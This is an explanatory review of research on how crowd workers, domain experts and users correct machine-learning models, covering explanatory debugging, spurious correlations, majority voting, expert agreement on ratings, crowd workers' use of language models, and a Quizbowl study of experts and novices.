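# Crowd workers, domain experts and users' mental models in the correction of machine-learning systems

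## How people correct a machine-learning model

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than from hand-written rules. To build a junk-mail filter, for instance, developers collect messages that people have already sorted, and a training procedure finds the numerical settings that best reproduce the sorting. These models make mistakes, and a person who knows the subject can often spot one without seeing inside the program. That person can then correct the model by relabelling the output, removing a word that the model relies on, lowering a weight or, with the language models of 2026, replying that the answer is wrong and explaining why. Research on this kind of correction goes by several names, including interactive machine learning, explanatory debugging and human-in-the-loop debugging. Much of it comes from human-computer interaction, where researchers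 give people a small model and watch what they do with it.

### Classifiers and their scores

Most of these small models are classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed categories. An example's label is the category it belongs to. A feature is a property of the input that the model uses. In an e-mail classifier, the features may be words, with a number for each word and folder that reflects how often the word appears in that folder.

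Developers divide their labelled examples into a training set, a development set and a test set. The model learns from the training set. Developers then score it on the development set, change it and score it again. After enough rounds, the changes begin to suit those particular examples, so developers judge the final model on the test set, which they have kept aside.

A common score is F1, which Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, used to compare corrected classifiers. It combines precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of true positives that the model finds. Suppose a test set holds 100 messages, 40 of them about gardening, and the classifier files 50 under gardening, 30 of them correctly. Precision is 30/50, or 0.60, and recall is 30/40, or 0.75.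 F1 is their harmonic mean:

2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

The harmonic mean of two numbers stays near the lower one when they are far apart. A classifier with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average of the two scores is 0.55.

### The correction loop

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of work on text models, divides correction into three steps. The system provides an explanation of itself, a person responds to the explanation, and the response is used to update the model. These steps can be carried out once or repeated many times.

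For example, a hypothetical classifier sorts messages into gardening and cycling folders by counting twenty words and symbols. Each folder holds 100 training messages, in which the twenty items occur 980 times in total. One cyclist signs off with a tilde, so the tilde occurs 59 times in the cycling messages and twice in the gardening ones. "Soil" occurs 39 times under gardening and 4 times under cycling. The classifier uses naive Bayes, the method in the 2015 study by Kulesza and colleagues. It adds one to every count so that no item has a probability of zero, converts the counts into probabilities, and multiplies the probabilities of the items in a message. The tilde has a probability of 60/1000 under cycling and 3/1000 under gardening, a ratio of twenty to one in favor of cycling. The ratio for "soil" is eight to one in favor of gardening.

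Suppose someone sends a message asking how wet the soil should be in spring and ends it with a tilde. None of the message's other words are among the twenty. The odds are 20/8, or 2.5 to one, in favor of cycling, so the classifier gives cycling a probability of 71% and files the message there. The link between the tilde and cycling is a spurious correlation. The tilde predicts the folder in the training data, but it isn't a reason for a message to belong there, and it fails to predict the folder for other people's messages.

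The system shows a person the two items, "soil" and a tilde, with their weights. She knows that anyone may type a tilde, so she removes it. After retraining without the tilde, the classifier takes "soil" as evidence for gardening at odds of about 7.5 to one. It therefore gives the message an 88% probability of being about gardening and puts it in the right folder.

Changing only the label does much less. If she had only moved the message to gardening, the retrained classifier would still treat the tilde as fifteen-to-one evidence for cycling, and it would send the same message back to cycling at about 65%. Four relabelled copies would be enough to move this message to gardening, but the tilde would still count nearly nine to one for cycling. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) make the general point that a person who supplies labels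 has no direct control over which inputs the system uses. They add that ordinary evaluation can easily miss this type of fault. If the test messages come from the same archive as the training messages, they also include the cyclist's messages, and relying on the tilde improves the classifier's test score.

A text classifier can learn to rely on punctuation that has nothing to do with a message's topic. Five of the studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni review use 20Newsgroups, a collection of messages from online discussion groups, in which some punctuation marks cluster in one topic because of how a few contributors write. In a 2016 experiment on that collection, Ribeiro and colleagues hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task platform, and showed them which words had driven a classifier's predictions on ten messages. The workers picked out words that should not have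 mattered, and the researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. They did this three times, and the classifier did better on new text after each round.

### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers one output, such as a message that was put in the cycling folder because it contained a tilde. A global explanation covers the whole model, such as a chart of all twenty features and their weights in each folder. A person may have to read many local explanations before finding a rare fault, while global explanations lose detail when the model is large. FIND, a 2020 tool by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, gives only global explanations of neural text classifiers. It worked better on obvious faults, such as gender bias in detecting abusive language, than on subtle ones, such as a change in the type of product under review.

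Explanations also differ in how they are produced. A naive Bayes classifier is transparent, so its explanation can show the actual numbers used in the calculation. Developers can't explain a large neural network this way, so they run a further procedure after the model has produced its output. Researchers call the result a post-hoc explanation. LIME, the method in Ribeiro's experiment, alters the input in many small ways, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results around that one prediction. The person then reads a description of this simple model rather than of the original one.

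In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes faithful explanations, which reflect the model's actual computation, from plausible ones, which make sense to a reader. A plausible explanation can still misdescribe what the model did, so someone who tries to correct the model by striking out a word in the explanation may be removing something the model hardly used. Kulesza and colleagues (2015) call for explanations that are both sound (true in what they state) and complete (with nothing important left out). They chose naive Bayes partly because it lets a designer come close to both.

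### What the person knows

People draw on three kinds of knowledge when they correct a model. With a classifier that sorts text into folders, a person who knows the subject knows that gardeners type tildes too. A person who knows machine learning expects the classifier to pick up any mark that happens to separate the folders. A person who knows this particular system knows that it counts twenty items, that the size of each folder also affects its calculation, and that someone removed a word last week.

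Knowledge of machine learning and knowledge of the subject often belong to different people. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe the usual division in applied projects: engineers read performance metrics and feature plots easily but lack the context, while clinicians, energy traders and road-safety managers have the context but little familiarity with the statistics. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to any single scale from novice to expert. They separate textbook knowledge, skill with tools and lived experience, each of which can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the "milieu", meaning the physical and social surroundings. Knowledge of the milieu is much broader than familiarity with one system and includes, for instance,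 the history of discriminatory lending behind a bank's data. They also point out that expertise carries over from one technology to another. Medical practitioners in one study wanted a primer on AI, but they already expected imperfect output and could think up test cases because they had worked with other clinical technology.

The four groups that recur in this research fall roughly as follows.

| | The subject | Machine learning | This particular system |
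|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker | Unknown until the researcher asks or screens | Unknown until the researcher asks or screens | Usually what the task instructions teach |
| Domain expert | Trained | Often little | None before working with it |
| Machine-learning practitioner | Varies | Trained | Deep for its builders, slight for others |
| End user | Varies; hard to beat on their own mail or taste | Varies | Grows with use |

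Whether someone is a crowd worker depends on how they were recruited, which doesn't determine how much they know. A retired nurse who takes tasks on Mechanical Turk is a crowd worker, but also a domain expert for a model that reads nursing notes. Novices can also be recruited elsewhere. For their 2015 study, Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 participants from the local community and a university, and excluded anyone whose programming experience went beyond an introductory course. These participants were novices in machine learning, but many were presumably familiar with the subject, which was telling hockey from baseball. Crowd platforms also let researchers require qualifications. So if crowd workers did badly at a correction task, that result alone doesn't show what they lacked. Many of the older studies required only modest subject knowledge anyway. When Stumpf and colleagues analysed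 people's free-form feedback to an e-mail classifier in 2009, they found that it drew mainly on common sense and a command of English.

Whatever they know beforehand, people soon form a mental model of the system, meaning working beliefs about how it behaves, why, and where it fails. In *Tell Me More*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) distinguish functional mental models, which are enough to use a system, from structural ones, which cover how and why it works. They compare this to knowing how to use a computer, which does not help anyone fix one that will not turn on.

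People who correct a model need beliefs about how it works because they have to guess what a correction will do. Someone who believes that the gardening classifier recognises topics will relabel the message, see the same mistake again and perhaps give up, whereas someone who believes that it counts marks will focus on the tilde. Teso and colleagues warn that uninformed feedback wastes annotators' effort and can damage the model. Mistaken beliefs can do more harm now that some systems act for their users. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* give the example of a programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files in a project's ignore list, which is meant for version-control software, and who may therefore send confidential data to an outside company. They also criticise researchers for using "mental model" interchangeably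 with "folk theory" or "sensemaking" and for measuring mental models in ways that are hard to compare.

### The field in 2021

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey is the best single overview of this research before large language models became dominant. They looked for studies that explained a text model to people and then used their feedback to repair it. They checked 234 papers from a keyword search by hand and, including papers they already knew of, found 15 such studies from 2009 to 2021.

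The 15 studies cover a narrow field. Thirteen include text classification, and all 15 are in English. Ten use naive Bayes, logistic regression or support vector machines, which were simple methods even at the time. Only two use pre-trained language models, which learn from a large body of general text before being adapted to a task. Those models, BERT and RoBERTa, are tiny compared with the language models of 2026. Ten studies use only local explanations, two use only global ones, and three use both.

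Each study used a single source of feedback. In seven, the researchers selected the participants, some with knowledge of machine learning and some without. Three used crowd workers. Four used no people. Koh and Liang (2017), for example, flipped a random 10% of the training labels and used the true labels in place of a person's answers. One study does not report its source. No study compares crowd workers with selected participants on the same task, so the survey cannot show which group corrects a model better. Nor had anyone tested which way of updating a model suits which task.

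Another reason for caution is that the faults in these experiments are often too easy to fix, a point made by Lakkaraju and colleagues in a 2020 tutorial and repeated in the survey. For example, a developer could remove the invented tilde by stripping all punctuation before training, without asking anyone.

### Correcting a language model

A person who corrects a chatbot goes through something like the same loop, in which she reads an output, responds, and something changes. A thumbs-down or a score resembles a label, since it applies to the whole answer and does not show where the fault is. Developers typically pool ratings from many people and train on them later, so a person may never see the effect of her rating.

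Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, grade written feedback by whether it conveys how to fix an answer, what is wrong with it, or only that it is wrong. They had a model plant an error in each answer to a set of hard questions, for instance by dropping the condition from a database command so that it would delete every account and not just the inactive ones. Then they asked two models to revise the answers with and without simulated feedback. Feedback raised the share of errors repaired from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller one. On real conversations, the gains were from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%, but these figures are rougher because the automatic check used to calculate them agreed only weakly with human annotators on these conversations.

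In these experiments, feedback changed the chatbot's answer but not the model's weights, which is the largest departure from the older loop. Removing the tilde from the gardening classifier corrects it for every later message, whereas the next user who asks the chatbot the same question can get the same mistake unless the developers collect the feedback and train on it. If they do, they have to decide whose corrections should apply to everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, which expresses a preference rather than correcting an error. When they had a model sort real feedback by whether it applied to all users who might ask the same thing, it put only 47.9% in that category. This problem hardly arises in an e-mail program that one person trains for herself.

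Developers who compare models also tend to use another model as the judge. In the study's real conversations where only the revision with feedback solved the problem, the judge preferred that revision in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

The explanation step has also changed or disappeared. Many users correct a language model from its answer alone. Others read a justification in prose or a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and they can ask the model questions about it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability (2025)* argues for models that explain themselves over several turns of conversation and adapt to what the user has misunderstood. Such text is far easier to read than a chart of word weights, but Sun's distinction still applies. A user who objects to the third step of a chain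 of thought cannot tell from the text whether that step contributed to the answer.

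## Choosing between crowd workers and domain experts

A developer seeking corrections can start by asking what a person would need to know to recognise the fault. Anyone who writes e-mail can see that a tilde has nothing to do with cycling. Suppose, though, that a classifier sorts photographs of diseased leaves into two fungal infections. Almost anyone could object if it relied on the colour of the plant pot, but if it relied on the outline of the spots, only someone trained in plant disease could say whether the outline separates the two infections. A typical crowd worker could therefore correct only the first fault, even though both belong to the same model and the same subject.

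Developers often don't know what the fault is until someone has found it, so they have to guess what knowledge is needed to find it. They can check their guess with little effort by giving an expert a small sample of the questions the crowd workers answered and seeing how far the answers agree.

### Faults that common knowledge can repair

The usual argument for crowd workers is based on an experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism. It correctly classified 94.0% of unseen messages from the same newsgroups. They then collected 819 web pages for each category, and it correctly classified only 57.3% of these, when guessing would give 50%. The newsgroup messages are full of header lines and authors' names that reveal the category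 only in those newsgroups.

Ten Mechanical Turk workers with a basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning took part in the first round. LIME picked out ten influential words in each message they saw, and the workers chose which words to delete. The researchers retrained the classifier separately for each worker's deletions, which produced ten classifiers. They showed each of these to five more workers to produce 50 classifiers, then repeated the step to get 250. None of the workers knew that the web pages existed.

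The paper plots the rise in accuracy on the web pages but doesn't state a final figure. For comparison, when the researchers themselves removed many of the misleading features by hand, accuracy rose from 57.3% to 69.0% on the web pages but fell to 88.6% on the newsgroups. A chain of three workers took just under 11 minutes in total. Such a chain removed about 200 words when a program chose the messages to cover many different influential words, and 157 when it chose them at random. The workers largely agreed, with at least half of them picking 174 of the 200 words.

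Common knowledge was enough here because the workers only had to judge whether a word had anything to do with religion. They could tell without knowing any theology that a contributor's surname is not a sign of atheism. They also only had to delete words, not say what the classifier should look at instead or how much weight to give it. Even so, deleting words after reading a handful of messages can go wrong. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) found that such local choices consistently led to problems on new data.

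In the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues studied another kind of fault by deliberately training a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed it to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, because they thought the task required some familiarity with spurious correlations. Before seeing any explanations, 12 of the 27 mentioned snow as a possible cue, and afterwards 25 did. The experiment included no crowd workers, so we can't tell whether the course was necessary. Once an explanation has highlighted the snow, crowd workers may find it as easy to object to as a surname.

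*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) applied the same approach to small convolutional neural networks, which reduce each text to 30 numbers before choosing a category. Each number is a learned feature that responds to certain short phrases, which FIND displays as a word cloud. Ten Mechanical Turk workers looked at each cloud and chose the category it suggested, or answered that it could be either. If the majority's choice differed from the way the network used the feature, the researchers switched the feature off and retrained the last layer.

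On the same religious newsgroups, the votes switched off an average of 14 of the 30 features. Macro F1, the mean of the F1 scores for the two categories, rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on Ribeiro's web pages. It fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the newsgroups, as one would expect once the model stopped using names such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider.

The fault in a second classifier was harder to see. It had learned to tell favourable from unfavourable opinions in clothing reviews, and the researchers tested it on reviews of music, restaurants and mixed products. Based on the workers' votes, they switched off six features, including one that responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which are common in favourable clothing reviews. The average score on the new reviews improved, but by less than in the religion task. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to most of the features being sound already.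 If they are right, it is not evidence that the workers missed faults.

Workers can also identify the information a model should use without seeing how the model behaves. Smirnova, Yang and Cudre-Mauroux (2024) tried this in *XCrowd* with relation extraction, the task of identifying how two things named in a sentence are connected, for instance that Fred and Percy are brothers. Workers on the Toloka platform first chose the relation and then highlighted the words that had led them to that choice. The researchers compared these highlights with the words that LIME, or a similar method called SHAP, rated as important to the model. The model may have failed to learn the importance of a word that only the workers highlighted, and it may be relying on a spurious correlation if it used a word they did not highlight.

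These workers had passed an English test, ranked in the platform's top tenth and got at least 60% of a set of training tasks right. Three of them worked on each sentence. An outside expert then annotated a random sample of 85 tasks. Measured against the expert's annotations, the workers' combined highlights had an F1 of 0.85 on one dataset and 0.92 on the other. Crowd workers who have been screened and trained can therefore come close to an expert when the knowledge required is a good command of English.

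XCrowd finds faults but leaves others to repair them. Its warnings about likely errors are also often wrong. The method that caught 98% of the mistakes made by one model, SpanBERT, was right in only 23% of its warnings, compared with 31% for random guessing in the same comparison. Another method was right in 51% of its warnings but caught only 43% of the mistakes.

### What a majority vote can and cannot fix

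Researchers who use crowd workers usually put each question to several of them and take the majority answer. If five workers answer independently and each is right with a probability of 0.7, the majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The 10 and the 5 count the ways of choosing which three or which four workers are right. Voting has raised the accuracy from 0.70 to about 0.84, and with eleven workers it would be 0.92. But if each worker is right with a probability of only 0.4, the same sum gives

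10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.317

and eleven workers would bring it down to 0.25. More votes remove independent slips, such as a misread word or a careless click. They entrench a misconception that most of the workers share.

Average accuracy can hide this. Suppose workers are right 90% of the time on six questions in ten, and 40% of the time on the other four because of a common misunderstanding. Their average is still 70%. A majority vote of five workers is right 99% of the time on the easy questions and 32% of the time on the hard ones, or 72% overall. The developer pays for five answers to each question and gains two percentage points. Agreement among the workers is a poor way to detect such misunderstandings, because a mistake that nearly everyone makes also produces high agreement.

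FIND reports something similar for gender bias. In one experiment, the classifier decided from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or a nurse. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues instructed workers not to treat gender words as evidence, and the workers' votes switched off about 11 of the 30 features. Bias, measured as the gap in error rates between groups, fell from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives. In the other experiment, the classifier detected abusive messages and tended to treat messages about women as abusive. The workers' votes switched off 12 features, and the bias increased.

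Many of the features in that second classifier detected phrases that were both abusive and about women. A worker who sees a cloud of such phrases and has to choose between "abusive" and "not abusive" will reasonably choose "abusive", which keeps the feature. Asking ten workers per question makes that outcome more certain. The researchers then asked one annotator to switch off every feature that involved gender words, whatever else it detected. This removed 18 features and reduced the bias on both test sets, except for one measure on one of them, but lowered macro F1 by 4% and 1%. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni later cited gender bias in abusive-language detection as a fault that FIND handles well, but the crowd workers had made the bias worse before this annotator reduced it. The annotator followed a different rule and did not need to know more than the workers, so a developer in that position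 would do better to rewrite the question than to hire an expert.

### Faults that need an expert

Some tasks are hard for laypeople even when the question is worded carefully. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni give the examples of identifying a document's author and spotting fake reviews, both in text classification. Workers who guess between two answers are right half the time, and taking a majority vote among an odd number of them does not improve on that. Parsing sentences and checking translations require linguistic knowledge, and correcting a model that classifies medical records requires someone who can read them.

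The form of the feedback can also require expertise. In one study from that survey, Yao and colleagues (2021) asked people to write out how they would reason about a model's mistakes. For a hate-speech classifier, the feedback might be that "dumb" comes directly before a hateful word, so the importance scores should go up for each word and for the two in combination. Giving this feedback takes only an ordinary knowledge of English, plus some idea of what an importance score is and what raising one would do, so a machine-learning practitioner is a more natural choice than a domain expert.

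Medical images need both kinds of understanding. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, ran one experiment with dermatology clinicians and another with laypeople. Both experiments used concept bottleneck models, neural networks that first score a list of concepts chosen by people and then compute an answer from those scores. For a photograph of skin, the concepts include "plaque" and "scale". Someone who disagrees with a score can change it with a slider that runs from 0 to 1, and the model recalculates its answer for that image, but the model itself doesn't change.

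Twelve clinicians, some of them trainees, each judged ten photographs showing either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on seven of the ten. Seven clinicians used the sliders to change the model's concept scores, making 93 changes in total. These changes generally maintained or improved the scores' accuracy, but mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses. Only 14 changed the diagnosis. The clinicians who used the sliders made the right diagnosis themselves 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not, a difference too small to be meaningful with twelve people.

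Furby and colleagues conclude that the network and the clinicians weigh the concepts differently. A dermatologist can correctly tell the network that a patch is scaly and still leave the diagnosis unchanged, or shift it in the wrong direction, because the network gives scaliness little weight or weighs it oddly. The clinicians knew enough dermatology to correct the concepts, but to correct the diagnosis they would also have needed to know how this network uses those concepts.

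In the other experiment, 104 people, most of them university staff or students, played Blackjack while a model suggested moves. Half had sliders, and 23 of those 52 people used them, making 243 changes. One model chose the right move in 98.9% of test cases. The other did so in 81.3%, because the researchers had trained it on cards with some unfamiliar designs. Slider changes improved the weaker model's moves or left them as good as before, but tended to make the stronger model's moves worse.

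The two experiments are a weak comparison of experts with laypeople, because nearly everything else differed too. The clinicians diagnosed from a single photograph without the patient's history, while the card players had a game with a published best strategy. The models, their accuracy and their concepts also differed. The laypeople ranged from novices to skilled players, and they weren't recruited as crowd workers. Furby and colleagues suggest that the clinicians treated the model as a second opinion while the laypeople followed it when unsure. That is plausible, but the difference between the tasks could also explain the pattern.

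None of these experiments gave crowd workers and domain experts the same faulty model to repair, and neither did any of the 15 in the 2021 survey. XCrowd comes nearest. One expert did the same highlighting as the workers on 85 tasks, but nobody repaired a model. In a study of Quizbowl, a trivia competition, experts and novices both answered questions with a model's help. In *Interpretable Instance-Based Text Classification for Social Science Research Projects*, Löfström, Löfström and Johansson had two groups judge explanations from a text classifier, but 24 non-experts took a web survey while six researchers and media staff answered a questionnaire with open questions. For now, the choice between crowd workers and experts rests mainly on reasoning about the knowledge required, because there is very little evidence from direct comparisons.

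### Rating what language models write

Direct comparisons are easier to find when people rate text than when they repair models. For language models this matters because developers often train on such ratings. The raw share of cases in which two raters agree is misleading, since they would sometimes agree by luck. Researchers therefore report a kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

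κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares ratings by crowd workers, experts and language models on 21 aspects of empathy. Agreement between crowd workers and experts was measured with weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The values ranged from 0.10 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33. Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 aspects.

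Collecting more votes does not remove a consistent tendency like this. The researchers attribute it to the workers' lack of training in the theories behind the rating scales. Whether it is an error depends on the purpose of the ratings. A developer who wants a chatbot to follow good counselling practice should prefer the experts' ratings, but one who wants to know whether ordinary people will feel understood can learn something from the crowd workers' higher scores.

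Two 2026 projects on legal material made opposite choices. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had practising attorneys, with a median of ten years' experience, rate legal work by language models. They produced 1,539 scores against written criteria and 1,530 choices between pairs of outputs. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) instead used 35 Prolific workers who were fluent in English and able to reason about evidence. These workers checked a language model's assessments of 435 pieces of evidence from 35 cases and adjusted 229 of them, or 53%. They rated the model's work 4.63 out of 7 on average. The adjustments show that the workers often disagreed with the model, but it would take a lawyer to establish whether the changes were improvements.

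Experts disagree with one another too. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports written for the same query. Two experts judging the same pair preferred the same report 71.4% of the time. They would agree about 50% of the time by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.428. Kappa was higher for law and regulation (0.503) and for science and technology (0.476) than for daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348).

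The paper treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model trained on these preferences. Whether that is right depends on why the experts disagree. If every pair has a better report and the experts sometimes make mistakes, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so an accuracy of about 83% each would produce 71.4% agreement. A majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time, and a good enough model could match that majority far more often than 71.4%. If the experts instead disagree because they value different things in a report, neither report is better, and the majority only shows which taste was more common among the three. The lower agreement on the arts and daily life suggests that taste plays some part.

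Discussion can help to distinguish mistakes from real disagreements, since an expert who made a mistake will usually concede it once someone explains it. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), five crowd workers and three experts labelled the same 498 online exchanges. The crowd workers' labels went to a majority vote without discussion, while the experts discussed theirs before voting. However, the three experts also wrote the paper, so a crowd worker could disagree with them by interpreting the guidelines differently from people who applied them every day.

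### Crowd workers who use language models

Many crowd workers now get help from a language model, so a developer who pays for human answers may get answers partly written by a model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 34% of Prolific participants admit to using language models for open-ended questions. Researchers have reduced this use, but not ended it, by blocking copy and paste, showing questions as images and telling participants not to use such tools.

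The choice of crowdsourcing platform makes a large difference. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk took the same five-minute survey. All were in the United States and had approval rates above 98%. Checks flagged 8% of the Prolific group and 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk group as using language models. In addition, 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk group and nobody in the Prolific group had closely related internet addresses, which may be a sign of people working together.

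Ribeiro et al. (2016) and Lertvittayakumjorn et al. (2020) both recruited workers on Mechanical Turk. A team that repeated their experiments there today might largely be collecting chatbot answers. However, the samples in the 2026 comparison are small, and a survey differs from a correction task. Workers have less reason to consult a chatbot when the job is to click on an irrelevant word.

Language-model use weakens voting more than the raw percentages suggest, because workers who consult the same model no longer make independent mistakes. If three of five workers submit the same wrong answer, the other two can't outvote them. With workers drawn at random, the chance that at least three of five use a language model is about 0.5% if 8% of all workers use one, 22% if 34% do, and 97% if 83.7% do. At 83.7%, a developer who pays for five votes will nearly always get a result that language models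 could have decided on their own.

The older evidence that pooled judgments can replace expertise predates large language models. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* traces the use of crowd workers in place of experts to a 2008 finding that the combined answers of non-experts could match those of experts on a range of language tasks. That finding led researchers to build many training sets and benchmarks from crowd work.

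### AI systems as correctors

If crowd workers pass questions on to a language model, a developer can also ask the model directly. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares crowd workers with language models. The researchers recruited 165 crowd workers in the United States, blocked copy and paste, and gave them the same codebook (written labelling instructions) that human coders and language models had used. The workers labelled the ten texts on which the models agreed with one another most and the ten on which they agreed least. The models' agreement with the human coders closely followed the coders' agreement with one another, and both fell on the harder texts. On both sets of texts, the crowd workers agreed with the coders less than the models did.

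*Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) cites a study with a similar result, in which GPT-4 outperformed both experts and crowd workers at annotating political messages on Twitter. But these are labelling tasks, where the question is already set and the person or model chooses from a list of answers. The equivalent in the gardening example is moving a message to the right folder, and that alone left the classifier relying on the tilde.

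A language model that corrects another may share its blind spots, particularly if the two learned from similar text. If it does, asking it five times won't help, just as asking several workers with the same misconception doesn't. The model judge in the tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues often preferred a failed answer to a working one, which is another reason for caution.

Some researchers have moved beyond labelling and let AI systems make the repairs. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) argue in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that such systems can dependably reduce unwanted behaviour in other models. They compare these systems with human researchers only indirectly, so the comparison doesn't show whether a domain expert would have made a better repair.

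## How well experts and novices notice a model's mistakes

People who check a model's outputs can accept a wrong one, which researchers call overreliance, and leave the error in place. They can also introduce an error by changing an output that was right, as when someone moves a correctly filed message to the wrong folder. In the main experiments, researchers give people a model's advice on a task and record how well they perform or how much they trust it. Nobody repairs the model afterwards, so the results are evidence about who would object to a mistake, but not about what the objection would achieve.

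### Quizbowl with a computer teammate

In Quizbowl, each question appears word by word, starting with obscure clues and ending with easy ones. A player can interrupt at any point by buzzing. A right answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses five. In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019) gave each player a computer teammate that suggested answers, while the player decided when to buzz and what to say.

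The teammate was a text-search program, not a neural network. It searched for the Wikipedia page or old Quizbowl question that best matched the words so far, offered the answer attached to that document, and updated its guess every four words. The researchers could display three kinds of explanation: a list of the ten best guesses with their scores, extracts from the matching documents (the evidence), and highlighting on the question words that produced the match. Each could be on or off, which gave eight conditions, including one with all three off. The software randomly chose a condition for each player on each question, so the researchers could compare the same player's answers with and without a given explanation.

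The researchers recruited 40 trivia enthusiasts through an online forum and 40 workers through Mechanical Turk, and called the enthusiasts experts and the workers novices. They didn't ask participants about their backgrounds, so a few of the novices may have known a lot of trivia. The 160 questions were new to the Quizbowl community. The novices had to answer at least twenty and finish with a positive score, and they usually stopped at twenty. The experts could answer as many as they liked, and there were prizes for finishing the set, which seven did. After dropping people who had answered very few questions, the researchers analysed 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices.

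A regression then estimated how much each explanation raised the chance of a right answer, allowing for the player's ability, the difficulty of the question and how early the player buzzed. Evidence and highlights helped both groups. Of the single explanations, evidence helped novices most and highlights helped experts most. The list of guesses was less useful than highlights. Experts gained something extra from seeing highlights and evidence together, but novices did not. For novices, combining the list of guesses with evidence had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. Feng and Boyd-Graber suspect that the novices had too much to read in the time available. The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in a plot.

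The explanations also affected how early people buzzed. Novices buzzed much later than experts when no explanations were shown. With explanations, they buzzed at about the same point as experts but were right less often. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too much, while experts ignored its bad suggestions.

### What the scoring rewards

The scoring helps to show what this early buzzing means. If a player thinks an answer has a probability p of being right, buzzing gains points on average when

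10p − 5(1 − p) > 0, or p > 1/3

So it can still be sensible to accept a guess that is probably wrong. A player who knew nothing could profit by accepting every guess from a program that was right 40% of the time.

The break-even point of one third applies only when the alternative to buzzing is never answering, but players can also wait for an easier clue. Buzzing at a confidence of 0.6 is worth 4 points on average, and buzzing later at 0.8 is worth 7. Against opponents, buzzing early is better if there is more than a 3/7 chance (43%) that someone else will answer correctly first. The experts played against one another, but the novices played alone to keep the task manageable. Novices therefore had no rival to beat, and they gave up points by buzzing on a doubtful guess that the next clue might have settled.

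Players can also buzz more readily without judging guesses any better. Suppose a program makes 100 guesses, 40 of them right, and players gain 10 points for accepting a right guess and lose 5 for accepting a wrong one. Two players each accept 50 guesses. One can tell good guesses from bad, so she accepts 35 right ones and 15 wrong ones and scores 275. The other can't, so she accepts 20 right ones and 30 wrong ones and scores 50. If the second player accepts all 100 guesses instead, her score rises to 100, but she misses all 60 of the program's mistakes. An explanation can likewise raise people's scores by making them bolder, without helping them notice mistakes, so a better score is weak evidence that someone could correct the model.

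The paper's conclusion makes it sound more certain than it is that the novices in the experiment judged the computer's guesses worse than the experts did. Experts know more of the answers themselves, so they would be right more often at any given point in the question even if they were no better at judging the computer. Counting the wrong guesses each group accepted would test this more directly. Feng and Boyd-Graber also point out that they can't tell how much of an improvement came from players using an explanation, because they didn't track where anyone looked. Switching off all the explanations also hid the computer's guess, so part of the benefit may have come from simply seeing a possible answer.

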